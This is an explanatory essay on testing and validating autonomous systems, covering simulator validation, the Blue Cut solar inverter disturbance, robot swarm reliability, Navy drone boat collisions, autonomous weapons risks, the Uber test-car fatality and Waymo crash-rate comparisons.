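The manufacturer also has to estimate the remaining uncertainty in the models' inputs, parameters and structure, and calculate how it affects the results. If uncertainty about grip means the stopping distance could be anywhere from 18 to 24 metres, the safety margin should allow for 24. Under the regulation, manufacturers should separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance.

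All this goes into a "simulation handbook" for the approval authority, which reviews it and may run its own physical tests. A simulation tool may need a full assessment or none, depending on how much its results influence the vehicle and how badly an error could hurt people.

The regulation's general text gives no numerical tolerance for the difference between simulation and reality. This is reasonable, since parking and motorway driving need different tolerances, but it relies heavily on the authority's engineers to recognise when a tolerance is too generous.

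The regulation requires the manufacturer to choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator will perform the same way in scenarios outside the validated set. Testing cannot guarantee this. For example, no number of gentle stops could establish how the simulator will perform for an emergency stop in the rain. Elsewhere, the regulation aims, more realistically, to define the limits within which the simulator can support an approval.

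### Five robots and a fire exit

Validating a swarm simulator is harder, because small errors in how each robot moves can add up to different group behaviour. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024, revised 2025), Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues at the University of Bristol compared a formal model, two simulators and real robots on the same task.

Five round robots, each 25 centimetres across, run a cloakroom in an arena 3.7 metres square. They wander at random, looking for three carriers, which are small platforms that hold coats. A robot drives under a carrier, lifts it and takes it to a strip along one wall. The robots must never enter a red zone in front of a fire exit, and at most one at a time may enter the amber zone around it.

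The simpler simulator treats carriers as circles, assumes that robots recognise every object correctly, and removes each carrier on delivery. The researchers ran it 1,000 times, for 200 simulated seconds each. The more detailed simulator includes friction, collisions and sensor noise, and runs the same code as the real robots. The researchers ran it ten times, then ran five trials with real robots, using overhead cameras to track them.

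The researchers built the formal model in PRISM, a model-checking program that calculates probabilities. They built one version from each simulator's data, so an error in a simulator would carry over into its model, and the agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

The robots broke the fire-exit rule at every level, but to different degrees. On average, there was a robot in the red zone for 73 of the 200 seconds in the real trials, but for only 46 in the detailed simulator. The amber zone held a single robot for 80 seconds in the real trials and 31 in the simulator, and more than one robot for 44 and 11 seconds. The simpler simulator seems to have been even further off, since the formal model built from its data has a robot in the red zone at only 14 of 200 time steps.

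Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the differences to the robots' random movements and to small inaccuracies that accumulate during a trial. They expect the gap might narrow if they averaged many more trials, but real trials cost too much for them to find out. Averaging would remove the differences due to chance but not a consistent error, such as real robots turning more slowly than simulated ones, and five trials are too few to tell which is larger. Part of the gap may also come from the tracking, because the cameras could not always detect robots under carriers. In the worst trial, they recorded positions only 79% of the time, and one robot went undetected for 22.8 seconds.

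The simulators were still accurate enough to show the designers that something had to change. The researchers suggest placing a radio beacon at the fire exit for the robots to avoid. But the simulators would be unreliable for checking whether the swarm stays within a limit. If the rule allowed a robot in the red zone for up to 60 seconds, the swarm would, on average, pass in the detailed simulator but fail in the arena.

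The comparison also exposed mistakes in the design process. The simpler simulator originally had no separate step for putting down a carrier, and the designers added one after the verification engineers objected. The formal model showed that the robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than working, so they could end up dodging one another indefinitely.

### The Blue Cut fire

A wrong environment model has already disrupted a fleet of solar inverters in service. On the morning of 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire broke out in southern California and spread towards several high-voltage lines. At 11:45 it caused a short circuit between two conductors of a 500-kilovolt line. Protective equipment cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, as designed. The fault did not cut off any solar plant, yet plants over a wide area reduced their output by 1,178 megawatts, about as much as a large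 nuclear reactor produces.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, investigated with its western regional body, WECC. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 megawatts of the loss to inverters that misread the grid's frequency. The North American grid runs at 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. These inverters measured a frequency below 57 Hz and disconnected, although the real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz.

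The inverters misread the frequency because the short circuit abruptly shifted the voltage wave. An inverter calculates frequency from how fast the wave moves through its cycle. If the wave jumps back by 18 degrees, a twentieth of a cycle, an instrument that measures for a sixtieth of a second records only 0.95 of a cycle and calculates 57 Hz. Over five seconds, the same jump would change the result by only 0.01 Hz. The inverters disconnected before the wave had settled because the manufacturers had set them to do so within 10 milliseconds.

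About 450 megawatts more was lost because many inverters stop supplying current when the voltage falls below 90% of normal. Those inverters took about two minutes to return to full output. Another 100 megawatts or so was lost when inverters tripped on a protective limit for direct current, for reasons the manufacturers had not yet explained. (The figures are rounded and add up to slightly more than the total.) The grid's frequency recovered in about seven minutes.

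All three kinds of environment model had failed. The inverters' estimate of the grid's frequency was wrong by almost 3 Hz. Their designers had relied on near-instantaneous frequency readings that were unreliable during a fault. The grid planners' simulators could not represent the misreading, so running more simulations would not have revealed the problem.

The inverters had nevertheless done what their manufacturers thought the rules required. A NERC standard specified how long generators must stay connected at each frequency, and its table listed "instantaneous trip" for 57 Hz and below. NERC meant that a generator could disconnect at that point if its equipment needed protection, but manufacturers thought it had to disconnect. An inverter built to this reading could pass every verification test, because the mistake was in the specification.

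To confirm the cause, the manufacturers fed recordings of the fault into their inverters. One inverter model calculated a frequency far below the true value. Its manufacturer and the California grid operator agreed that these inverters should wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency and two seconds for high frequency. They also shortened the wait before restarting from about five minutes to 150 seconds.

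The low-voltage problem was harder to fix. One manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage. Some other manufacturers had gone out of business, which shows that a fleet can still be in service when the people who know how to correct it are no longer available.

The fire caused 15 faults that day, and 11 of them led to no loss of solar power. Those 11 could easily have given engineers a false sense of security. Once engineers knew what to look for, they found 11 similar losses between August 2016 and May 2017.

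The investigators also simulated a worst case, in which every large solar plant that experienced low voltage disconnected. In WECC's simulation, about 7,200 megawatts disconnected and the frequency fell to 59.37 Hz, low enough to trigger automatic power cuts to customers. An extrapolation from past disturbances gave 59.18 Hz for the same loss. In the local utility's simulation, about 5,600 megawatts disconnected and the frequency fell to 59.62 Hz, which would probably have avoided the power cuts. The results differed partly because of the amount of solar power affected and partly because of assumptions about how other power stations and customers' equipment would respond, so anyone who had seen only one result would have trusted it too much.

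### Models that do not match the equipment

NERC counted ten large disturbances of this kind between 2016 and 2024. They totaled nearly 15,000 megawatts, about two-thirds of it since 2020. In June 2024 NERC asked the owners of large solar, wind and battery plants for their equipment settings, and it compared the data for 150 plants with the models planners use. The table shows some of the results (NERC 2025). The middle column compares the settings owners reported from the field with the model of the whole regional grid. The right-hand column compares two versions of the owner's own model: the values the owner typed in and the computer file it submitted.

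| Setting | Field matches grid model | Owner's two model versions match |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to frequency changes (yes or no) | 87% | 96% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 30% | 69% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 46% | 69% |
| Frequency at which low-frequency response starts | 35% | 54% |
| Frequency at which high-frequency response starts | 33% | 51% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage mode starts | 27% | 93% |
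| Voltage at which high-voltage mode starts | 37% | 95% |

The voltage settings show that comparing models with one another can't replace checking the equipment. The owners' two model versions were almost always consistent, but the low-voltage setting in the grid model matched the one reported from the field for barely a quarter of plants.

Some of the mismatches may be mistakes in the survey. Many owners did not have the data at hand and relied on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the forms, and NERC had to extend the deadline because so few replied. But an owner who doesn't know a plant's settings can't keep its model accurate. According to RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date*, only 7% of owners follow federal guidance to submit both a standard model and one specific to the manufacturer.

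In May 2025 NERC issued an alert at its highest level. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) notes that planners had not predicted the major disturbances and that NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards. The failure to reproduce them is more serious. Planners may miss a disturbance because they didn't think of the right fault, but anyone simulating it afterwards already knows where and when the fault occurred. If the simulation is still wrong, the equipment models are probably wrong.

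The alert urges owners to obtain reports that compare each model with measurements of the real product, to check that the installed settings match the ones planners studied, and to record every software change. Owners had to reply, but the alert itself carries no penalty for ignoring its advice.

Software changes deserve attention because they can make an accurate model wrong. CAISO, NERC, and WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025) describes four disturbances between March and June 2024, with losses of 532 to 1,046 megawatts. In one, owners had already changed their inverters' settings to prevent such losses, but a firmware update restored the old settings and the plants tripped again. If the owners had updated a model to match the changed settings, it would have been wrong from the day of the firmware update. Robotaxi operators face the same risk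 whenever they update the cars but not the simulator.

Mandatory rules are replacing voluntary advice. According to Texas RE's *NERC Standards Development Update for FERC Order 901*, the federal energy regulator approved new standards in February 2026 for checking the models of individual plants and of the whole system. Standards for the planning and operational studies that use these models were still in the approval process in August.

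There are some signs of improvement. ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026), from a working group of the Texas grid operator, record that every loss of this kind in Texas in 2025 stayed below 500 megawatts, the level at which NERC classes a loss as a significant event. But one year in one state is not much evidence. The minutes also record that plant controllers again measured frequency wrongly during faults and interfered with turbines and inverters, nine years after the Blue Cut fire.

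### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

German engineers recognised a similar shared fault before it caused a blackout. The European grid runs at 50 Hz, and its frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use. German rules had long required small solar systems to disconnect as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was harmless when there were few such systems, but by about 2010 they could supply many thousands of megawatts on a sunny day. The reserve for sudden losses across continental Europe was about 3,000 megawatts. A modest rise in frequency could have switched off so much solar power at once that the frequency collapsed.

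In 2012 the German government ordered a retrofit of about 315,000 existing solar systems. Cost estimates ranged from 65 million to 175 million euros, or roughly 200 to 560 euros per system. The new settings spread the disconnections over a range of higher frequencies or reduced each system's output gradually. New inverters already had to respond gradually, and building in that response is much cheaper than sending electricians to change installed systems.

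Engineers could find this fault by calculation because the dangerous behaviour was written into the rules. They only had to multiply the number of systems by their output and compare the result with the reserve. No such calculation would have revealed the Blue Cut fault, because no rule or planning model included the possibility that a short circuit could make an inverter misread the frequency. Even in Germany, the rule had been in force for years before its consequences for a large fleet drew much attention.

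A robotaxi operator can make the same kind of calculation for every condition that triggers a safe stop.

### Situations nobody included

If a simulator's designers leave out standing water, none of its scenarios will include a flood, no matter how many it generates. Real floods and closed lanes have caused unexpected problems for robotaxis in service, despite their developers' simulations.

Engineers can find more situations to plan for by asking firefighters, road crews and farmers what they see on the roads, or by studying accidents in other industries, but these methods don't show when the list is complete. The European Union therefore requires manufacturers to keep reporting after approval. A manufacturer that changes its vehicles to deal with a serious, newly discovered safety problem must report this within one month, including any scenario it had not anticipated.

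Such reports can also help estimate how much is still missing. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a robotaxi fleet has logged 10,000 unusual encounters, and 40 kinds appear only once in the log, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. If the fleet logs 500 unusual encounters a day, about two a day will be of a kind the fleet has not logged before.

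The estimate does not indicate what the new encounters will be or whether the cars will handle them safely. Like the 3/n bound, it holds only while the surroundings stay the same.

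## Physical trials: test tracks, robot laboratories and military exercises

Developers can find some unexpected problems before the public does by running real devices where a failure does little harm, such as on a closed track, in a laboratory or at sea. A physical trial uses real brakes, motors and radio links instead of simulated ones. But each run takes staff and equipment, so a trial may have ten runs where a simulation has a million. Trials can reveal common faults, including ones nobody thought to simulate, but they have too few runs to measure how often rare faults occur.

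### An independent driving test

Robotaxi companies mostly test their own cars and publish few details. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that independent testers examine the cars instead, without access to the software. The University of Michigan researchers want to measure what they call behavioural safety, since a car with no broken parts can still drive dangerously, for example by lingering in another driver's blind spot or braking so hard the car behind runs into it.

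Researchers have proposed a competency test and a driving test for self-driving cars. The competency test, like a human driving exam, covers a fixed list of skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. To set the difficulty of the cut-in cases, the researchers took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and calculated how hard the car behind would have to brake for each combination of distance and speed. A high-risk case requires harder braking than about 99% of the recorded drivers used. The testers leave out cases that are trivial or that require harder braking than any recorded driver used. They run each of the others three times, and a car that crashes in any run fails the skill.

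The driving test puts the car in full traffic for whole trips. Some of the simulated drivers behave dangerously more often than real ones do, but importance sampling corrects for this, so the test yields an estimated crash rate. Since nobody chooses the situations in advance, the test can also produce failures that nobody had thought to test for.

### Autoware's results in simulation

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) gives the results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. All the scores come from a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, in daylight and dry weather with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour.

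Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills in the competency test. It followed other vehicles, stopped at red lights and yielded to pedestrians at crosswalks without crashing, often more cautiously than a human driver would. The table lists the 8 skills it failed, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Situation | Runs | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 99 | 78 |
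| Oncoming vehicle strays into the car's lane | 153 | 109 |
| Another vehicle turns left across the car's path | 297 | 165 |
| Another vehicle merges into a roundabout | 222 | 102 |
| The car turns right | 111 | 36 |
| The car merges into a roundabout | 120 | 8 |
| Another vehicle turns right | 216 | 6 |
| The car turns left across traffic | 273 | 7 |

Whether a car passes depends partly on how many runs the testers can do. Autoware crashed in about 2.6% of its left turns. If each run had carried that risk independently, the software would have had a 46% chance of passing a 30-run test and an 88% chance of passing a five-run test.

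In the driving test, Autoware completed or attempted about 3,500 laps. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of 3 per million miles for human drivers in Michigan. The researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave it the exact position of every vehicle, so sensor errors can't explain the high rate.

The estimate depends on the simulated drivers behaving like real ones. To check this, the researchers measured how often these drivers crash with one another and found 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real figure. This supports the simulation of ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show how people would react to a car that stops for no obvious reason. Still, the simulated drivers would have to be very unrealistic to account for a factor of 1,000.

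The laps also exposed specific faults. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path around a vehicle that was edging in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a fixed list of scenarios would probably have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. At a junction, Autoware stopped in the middle of a left turn to yield to a vehicle facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights. When it had right of way, it also tended not to yield until an aggressive driver was already in its path, which led to several crashes.

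### A real car in virtual traffic

The researchers then moved to the physical track, mainly to show that the tests would work there. They tested how a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software responded to a vehicle turning left across its path and to a child crossing the road outside a crosswalk. A dummy car and a dummy child stood on motorised platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The testers added only a precise satellite receiver to the car, which triggered the platforms' movement.

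The Tesla passed all ten cases, five for each skill. Autoware had failed both skills badly in simulation, but the comparison is not fair because Autoware faced 132 cases, each repeated three times. If the ten cases were a random sample, a car that fails one case in four would still have about a 6% chance of passing them all.

For the driving test, the researchers used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware. Filling the track with robotic dummies would have been impractical, so the Lincoln drove alone while a computer supplied virtual traffic. The car's software received the virtual vehicles' positions, and those vehicles responded to the Lincoln's movements. In one run, a virtual vehicle ran a red light and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it. The researchers saw several kinds of crash, as they had in simulation, but they give no crash rate for the track. The car's perception software was again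 switched off, so the trial added real steering, braking and tyres but did not test how well the car detects its surroundings.

Track tests can measure a car's crash rate in a practical amount of time only if the car crashes often. A car that has 3 crashes per 1,000 miles and averages 15 miles per hour in ordinary traffic crashes about once every 22 hours. A car as safe as a human driver would crash about once in two and a half years of non-stop driving. Virtual traffic shortens the testing because it lets testers use importance sampling on the track too.

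The study doesn't show how safe commercial robotaxis are. Liu and colleagues concede that Autoware may not perform as well as systems such as Waymo's, and ten cases are too few to show much about Tesla's. They also tested one car at a time and did not study congestion, though they mention that Cruise robotaxis blocked junctions in San Francisco.

### Ten robots and a beacon

Testing a group of robots is cheaper in a laboratory. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) questioned the common claim that swarms are reliable because they contain so many robots, since many swarms need several working robots to do anything. If each of ten robots independently had a 10% chance of failing, all ten would fail in only one in 10 billion missions, but this would be the swarm's failure rate only if one working robot could do the job.

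The experiments used a swarm of ten small wheeled robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot can detect the beacon but not its direction. Robots that detect the beacon keep slightly farther from their neighbours than robots whose view of it is blocked by others. Together with a rule that draws stragglers back to the group, this difference makes the swarm drift towards the beacon. The method needs at least five robots to work.

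The researchers then made robots fail on purpose and measured how long the rest took to leave them behind, which they call the self-repair time. Each figure is an average over ten runs unless stated otherwise. The swarm took 328 seconds to pass a given point when nothing failed. It took 387 seconds with one completely dead robot and 453 with two, because the others drove round them.

A robot whose motors had failed but whose infrared signals still worked was much worse, because the others treated it as a member of the group and stayed close to it, which held the swarm back. One such robot raised the self-repair time to 879 seconds. With two, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, after taking an average of 1,279 seconds to break free, and left up to three healthy robots behind.

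### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield used these measurements to predict what would happen in larger swarms. Their model calculates the chance that at least k of N robots are still working after a time t:

R = Σ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N − i), summed from i = k to N, where p = e^(−t/M).

Here p is the chance that one robot is still working, M is its average time to failure, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. The researchers set M at eight hours, a figure from an earlier study of 13 robots from three manufacturers. They assumed that a swarm can free itself if at least 90% of its robots work, because the ten robots always coped with one anchor but not with two.

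The self-repair time t grows with the number of robots, N. A larger swarm is wider, so it must travel farther before its last robot passes the failed one, and it also moves more slowly. The width is proportional to the square root of N and the speed is inversely proportional to it, so dividing distance by speed gives a self-repair time proportional to N. Ten robots took 879 seconds, so the model uses 87.9 seconds per robot.

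For 40 robots, t is 3,516 seconds, or about 59 minutes, and p is 0.885. The swarm needs 36 working robots, and the formula gives a 51% chance that it has at least that many. The other rows of the table use the same formula.

| Robots | Self-repair time | Failures expected in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
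| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 147 minutes | 26 | 10 | below 0.001 |

A swarm of 40 robots can tolerate four times as many failures as a swarm of 10, but about 15 times as many occur before it can break free, because there are four times as many robots and each has four times as long to fail.

The model is pessimistic by design, since it treats every failure as an anchor. Its numbers are rough, because nobody tested a swarm of 40 and the 90% rule comes from experiments with ten robots. Bjerknes and Winfield suspected that their own robots failed more often than once in eight hours because of a poor battery connector. The formula also assumes that robots fail independently. If the same connector came loose in many robots at once, even the small swarm would do worse than in the table. But the general argument holds for any swarm in which failures accumulate faster than the group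 can escape them.

The experiments suggest that a robot that can't move could reduce the delay by switching off its infrared signals, so that its neighbours treat it as an obstacle. Based on the measured times, the delay would fall from 879 seconds to about 387, but the robot would first have to detect that its motors had failed. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) recommends acting even earlier, since many faults develop gradually. In almost all the cases tested, repairing robots before they hindered the swarm worked as well as or better than waiting until they did.

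### Drone boats off California

Larger machines make trials dangerous for the people who run them. In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off the California coast when one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its starboard side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from two rival American companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Japan Times (2025) carried Reuters' August report of the collision. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) called the collision apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

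A few weeks before, during a separate Navy test, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. According to the Reuters text in Dawn, one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the events attributed both accidents to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both companies declined to comment.

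If the explanation is right, testing each program separately might not have revealed the fault, because it arose where two programs exchanged commands. The collision also shows why a trial should include several boats. A stalled boat that would be only a nuisance on its own becomes an obstacle when others are moving at speed nearby. The published account doesn't explain why the second boat failed to avoid the stalled one.

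*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), from the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, had already recommended trials of this kind to the American military. It proposed that different autonomous systems operate together in regular joint exercises as well as in simulation, and that a central body take responsibility for testing how they interact. Otherwise, the maker of each boat could reasonably regard the other boat as someone else's responsibility.

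### Why armed fleets are the hardest case

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) defines an accident with an autonomous weapon as a failure that harms unintended people, or harms people at an unintended time or place. The paper uses Google's self-driving cars to illustrate how hard it is to rule out such accidents by testing. The cars had driven more than two million kilometres on real roads, and Google still wanted considerably more testing before selling them. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine equivalent testing for weapons that choose their own targets.

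Part of the difficulty is that an enemy changes the conditions on purpose. A robotaxi operator can restrict its cars to streets it has tested, and nobody controls the weather there to make them fail. Suppose a drone mistakes buses for military lorries in thick smoke, and smoke occurs in 1 test flight out of 10,000. Testers might never see the error, or might consider it acceptably rare. An enemy who lights fires to hide its vehicles could make smoke common, and the clean test record would then be almost useless for judging the danger to buses. Jamming radio links could have a similar effect by cutting off the operators who might have stopped the attack.

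Militaries also can't rehearse war in full. An exercise can include dummy targets and soldiers who play the enemy, but not an unfamiliar opponent fighting to survive, or frightened civilians behaving in ways the planners didn't script. In Scott Sagan's summary of normal accident theory, which UNIDIR reproduces, organisations can't train for operations they haven't imagined or that are too dangerous to practise.

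Military aims can conflict with safety, too. UNIDIR notes that a commander may prefer radio silence to supervising the weapons, to surprise the enemy. The commander may also not want the weapons to be too predictable, since that makes them easier to counter. In principle, a weapon could be predictable only to its own side, but this becomes harder to maintain once the enemy has seen it in action.

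Opaque software makes these problems worse. Porter and colleagues argue that testers who can't see how a system makes decisions can't infer how it will behave in situations they haven't tested. They also report that several military systems with understandable software were opaque to testers because the manufacturers treated the code as proprietary.

The Michigan researchers, by contrast, consider it an advantage that their tests require no knowledge of a car's software, because this makes them fair to every manufacturer. Both positions are reasonable. Testers can estimate a car's crash rate in Michigan without knowing its software, because they can sample the traffic there. Weapons testers depend far more on understanding the weapon because they can't sample a future war.

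Accidents could be more serious with larger fleets. UNIDIR cites a concern that opposing autonomous weapons could react to one another faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs have caused sudden crashes in financial markets. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin deals mostly with deliberate use of drone armies, but briefly suggests that someone could launch a centrally controlled army by mistake, and compares this with the near-accidents involving nuclear weapons. He adds that a drone that loses its target could travel farther than a stray shell, or wait much longer before striking. He puts the chance that drone swarms alone cause human extinction at about 1%, through a chain of events that includes an accidental command, but this is a guess rather than a calculation from failure data.

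### Can testing and limits on use suffice?

UNIDIR mentions a ban or moratorium as one response, but also reports that some legal scholars prefer technical standards, verification and fail-safe measures. Some states would rely on the national procedures they already use for new weapons. Optimists can also point to aircraft carriers and other high-reliability organisations, which handle dangerous technology with few accidents.

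Porter and colleagues offer the most practical version of this view. They accept that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. For these, they propose a method modelled on how hospital doctors are trained. The military would first certify only the least risky function, such as surveillance, and use it under supervision. During real missions, the system would record what it would have done with its riskier functions. If those recorded choices were good enough, the military would gradually let the system do more and supervise it less.

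Simple limits can be added to any stage, and they are easier to verify than a machine's judgement. Turchin mentions drones that can't leave a defined area and drones that switch themselves off after ten hours, which prevents them from waiting for weeks and then attacking a farmer.

This approach should catch many ordinary faults. A boat that accelerates without a command, for example, will probably do so in peacetime too. The approach is less convincing for errors that an enemy provokes. A drone that only records its decisions never fires, so the enemy has no reason to respond and the designers don't learn how the enemy would. A boundary also doesn't help if the drone misidentifies a bus inside it. The case for testing and limits is therefore much stronger for weapons used against missiles over open sea than for those that look for people in a town. Porter and colleagues also want testers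 to measure how quickly an enemy can find a weakness and how quickly the developers can correct it, which in effect accepts that no set of tests will be final.

### Bystanders who have not agreed to a trial

Robotaxi companies eventually have to test among people who never volunteered, whereas a navy can clear a stretch of sea. In 2018 an Uber test car, a Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking and other factory safety systems to reduce what it called erratic behaviour while it tested its own software. That software detected Herzberg but failed to classify her as a pedestrian and did not brake. The safety driver was distracted and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

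Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, compare such trials with medical research and propose borrowing three of its rules:

- *Informed consent*: developers should tell people that they are part of an experiment, explain its purpose and risks, and give them a real chance to opt out.
- *Standard of care*: a trial should not take away protection that already exists. Uber broke this rule when it switched off Volvo's emergency braking system.
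- *Adverse event reporting*: developers should publish the harm that occurs, and could agree in advance on a level at which testing must stop.

One argument against requiring individual consent is that pedestrians can't opt out of a street, so a single resident's refusal would stop a trial and none would ever take place. If robotaxis turned out to be safer than human drivers, people would die because of the delay. Societies already let learner drivers practise in public without asking each passer-by, and on this view an elected government that permits a trial consents on everyone's behalf in the same way.

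The comparison with learners is only partly persuasive, because a bad update can affect every car in a fleet, while a learner's mistakes affect only one. Millar and Heppner also don't ask for randomised trials or burdensome tests before every release. Passengers can give full consent. For bystanders, a city could require public notice, a permit and a way to complain, which is weaker than consent in medicine but feasible.

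The other two rules don't depend on each bystander's agreement. Uber switched off Volvo's factory system because two programs that both control the brakes may interfere with each other. But its engineers could have resolved the conflict on a track, or kept the factory system active until their own had proved at least as good. An insurance industry researcher thought the factory system might have prevented Herzberg's death.

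Reporting failures matters more in a fleet trial than in a drug trial. A patient's bad reaction may come from that patient's unusual biology, but when software causes one car to fail, every other car is running the same software. An operator therefore needs a rule for when one car's failure should halt the whole trial, and a way to halt it without leaving every car stopped in the road.

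## Crash records of fleets in service

Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to the company. That is far enough to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers on the same kinds of street. The comparison requires a crash count and a distance for each group, and researchers have to decide which crashes and which miles to include. Those decisions can make the same fleet look much safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

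### One comparison, worked from published counts

The most detailed outside comparison is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examines Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

The researchers first measured exposure, the distance over which a crash could have happened. Waymo reported 49.957 million driverless miles for those cities and years, and human drivers covered 221,992 million miles, according to federal statistics. Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use freeways, so the researchers removed freeway miles and crashes from the human figures.

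Matching the crashes was harder. State records include human drivers' crashes only if someone reported them to the police. Robotaxi companies report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and until June 2025 they had to report even the slightest contact. The three researchers therefore read the companies' accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. If no two of them agreed, all three discussed the case.

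This left 64 crashes for Waymo and 901,525 for human drivers. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles (64/49.957), 68% fewer than the human drivers' 4.06 (901,525/221,992).

Chance could explain part of the difference, because 64 is a small count and contributes almost all the uncertainty in the ratio. Multiplying and dividing the ratio by e^(1.96·√(1/64 + 1/901,525)), or about 1.28, gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, so the true reduction is probably between 60% and 75%.

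More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, which could have distorted the average. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's mileage there predicts 192 crashes, compared with 203 from the pooled rate. This changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%. Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

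The definition of a crash matters much more. The table compares Waymo's crash rate in driverless miles, under three definitions, with the human rate of 4.06.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the researchers' sample, however minor | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable, including doubtful cases | 64 | 1.3 | 68% lower |
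| Clearly police-reportable | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The first row is unfair to Waymo because it compares all of Waymo's crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes serious enough to report. Teoh and colleagues used the second definition, which is more cautious than the third. It may still miss some crashes, since the federal reports mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable. If the same share of Waymo's driverless crashes belonged in the count, its rate would still be about 44% lower than the human rate.

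Waymo reported the mileage itself, but it would have had to overstate the figure threefold to hide a crash rate as high as that of human drivers. Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped Waymo staff write a checklist for studies of this kind, though they made their own judgments about the crashes in this study.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo counts outcomes that are recorded more reliably for both its cars and human drivers, such as injuries and airbag deployments, so that it doesn't have to judge each crash. Its peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and divides the crashes into eleven types. Jang (2026) reports in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier Waymo paper, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

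The company now updates these comparisons online. The table shows its results to June 2026. The first three pairs of counts were calculated from the published reductions, and the last six rows are types of injury crash.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
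| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's previous release, with data to March 2026, covered 220.6 million miles and reported a 94% reduction in crashes with serious injuries. That figure also implies three such crashes, so the improvement to 95% comes from additional miles without a fourth. The count may still rise, because Waymo classifies an injury as serious only after it has the police report.

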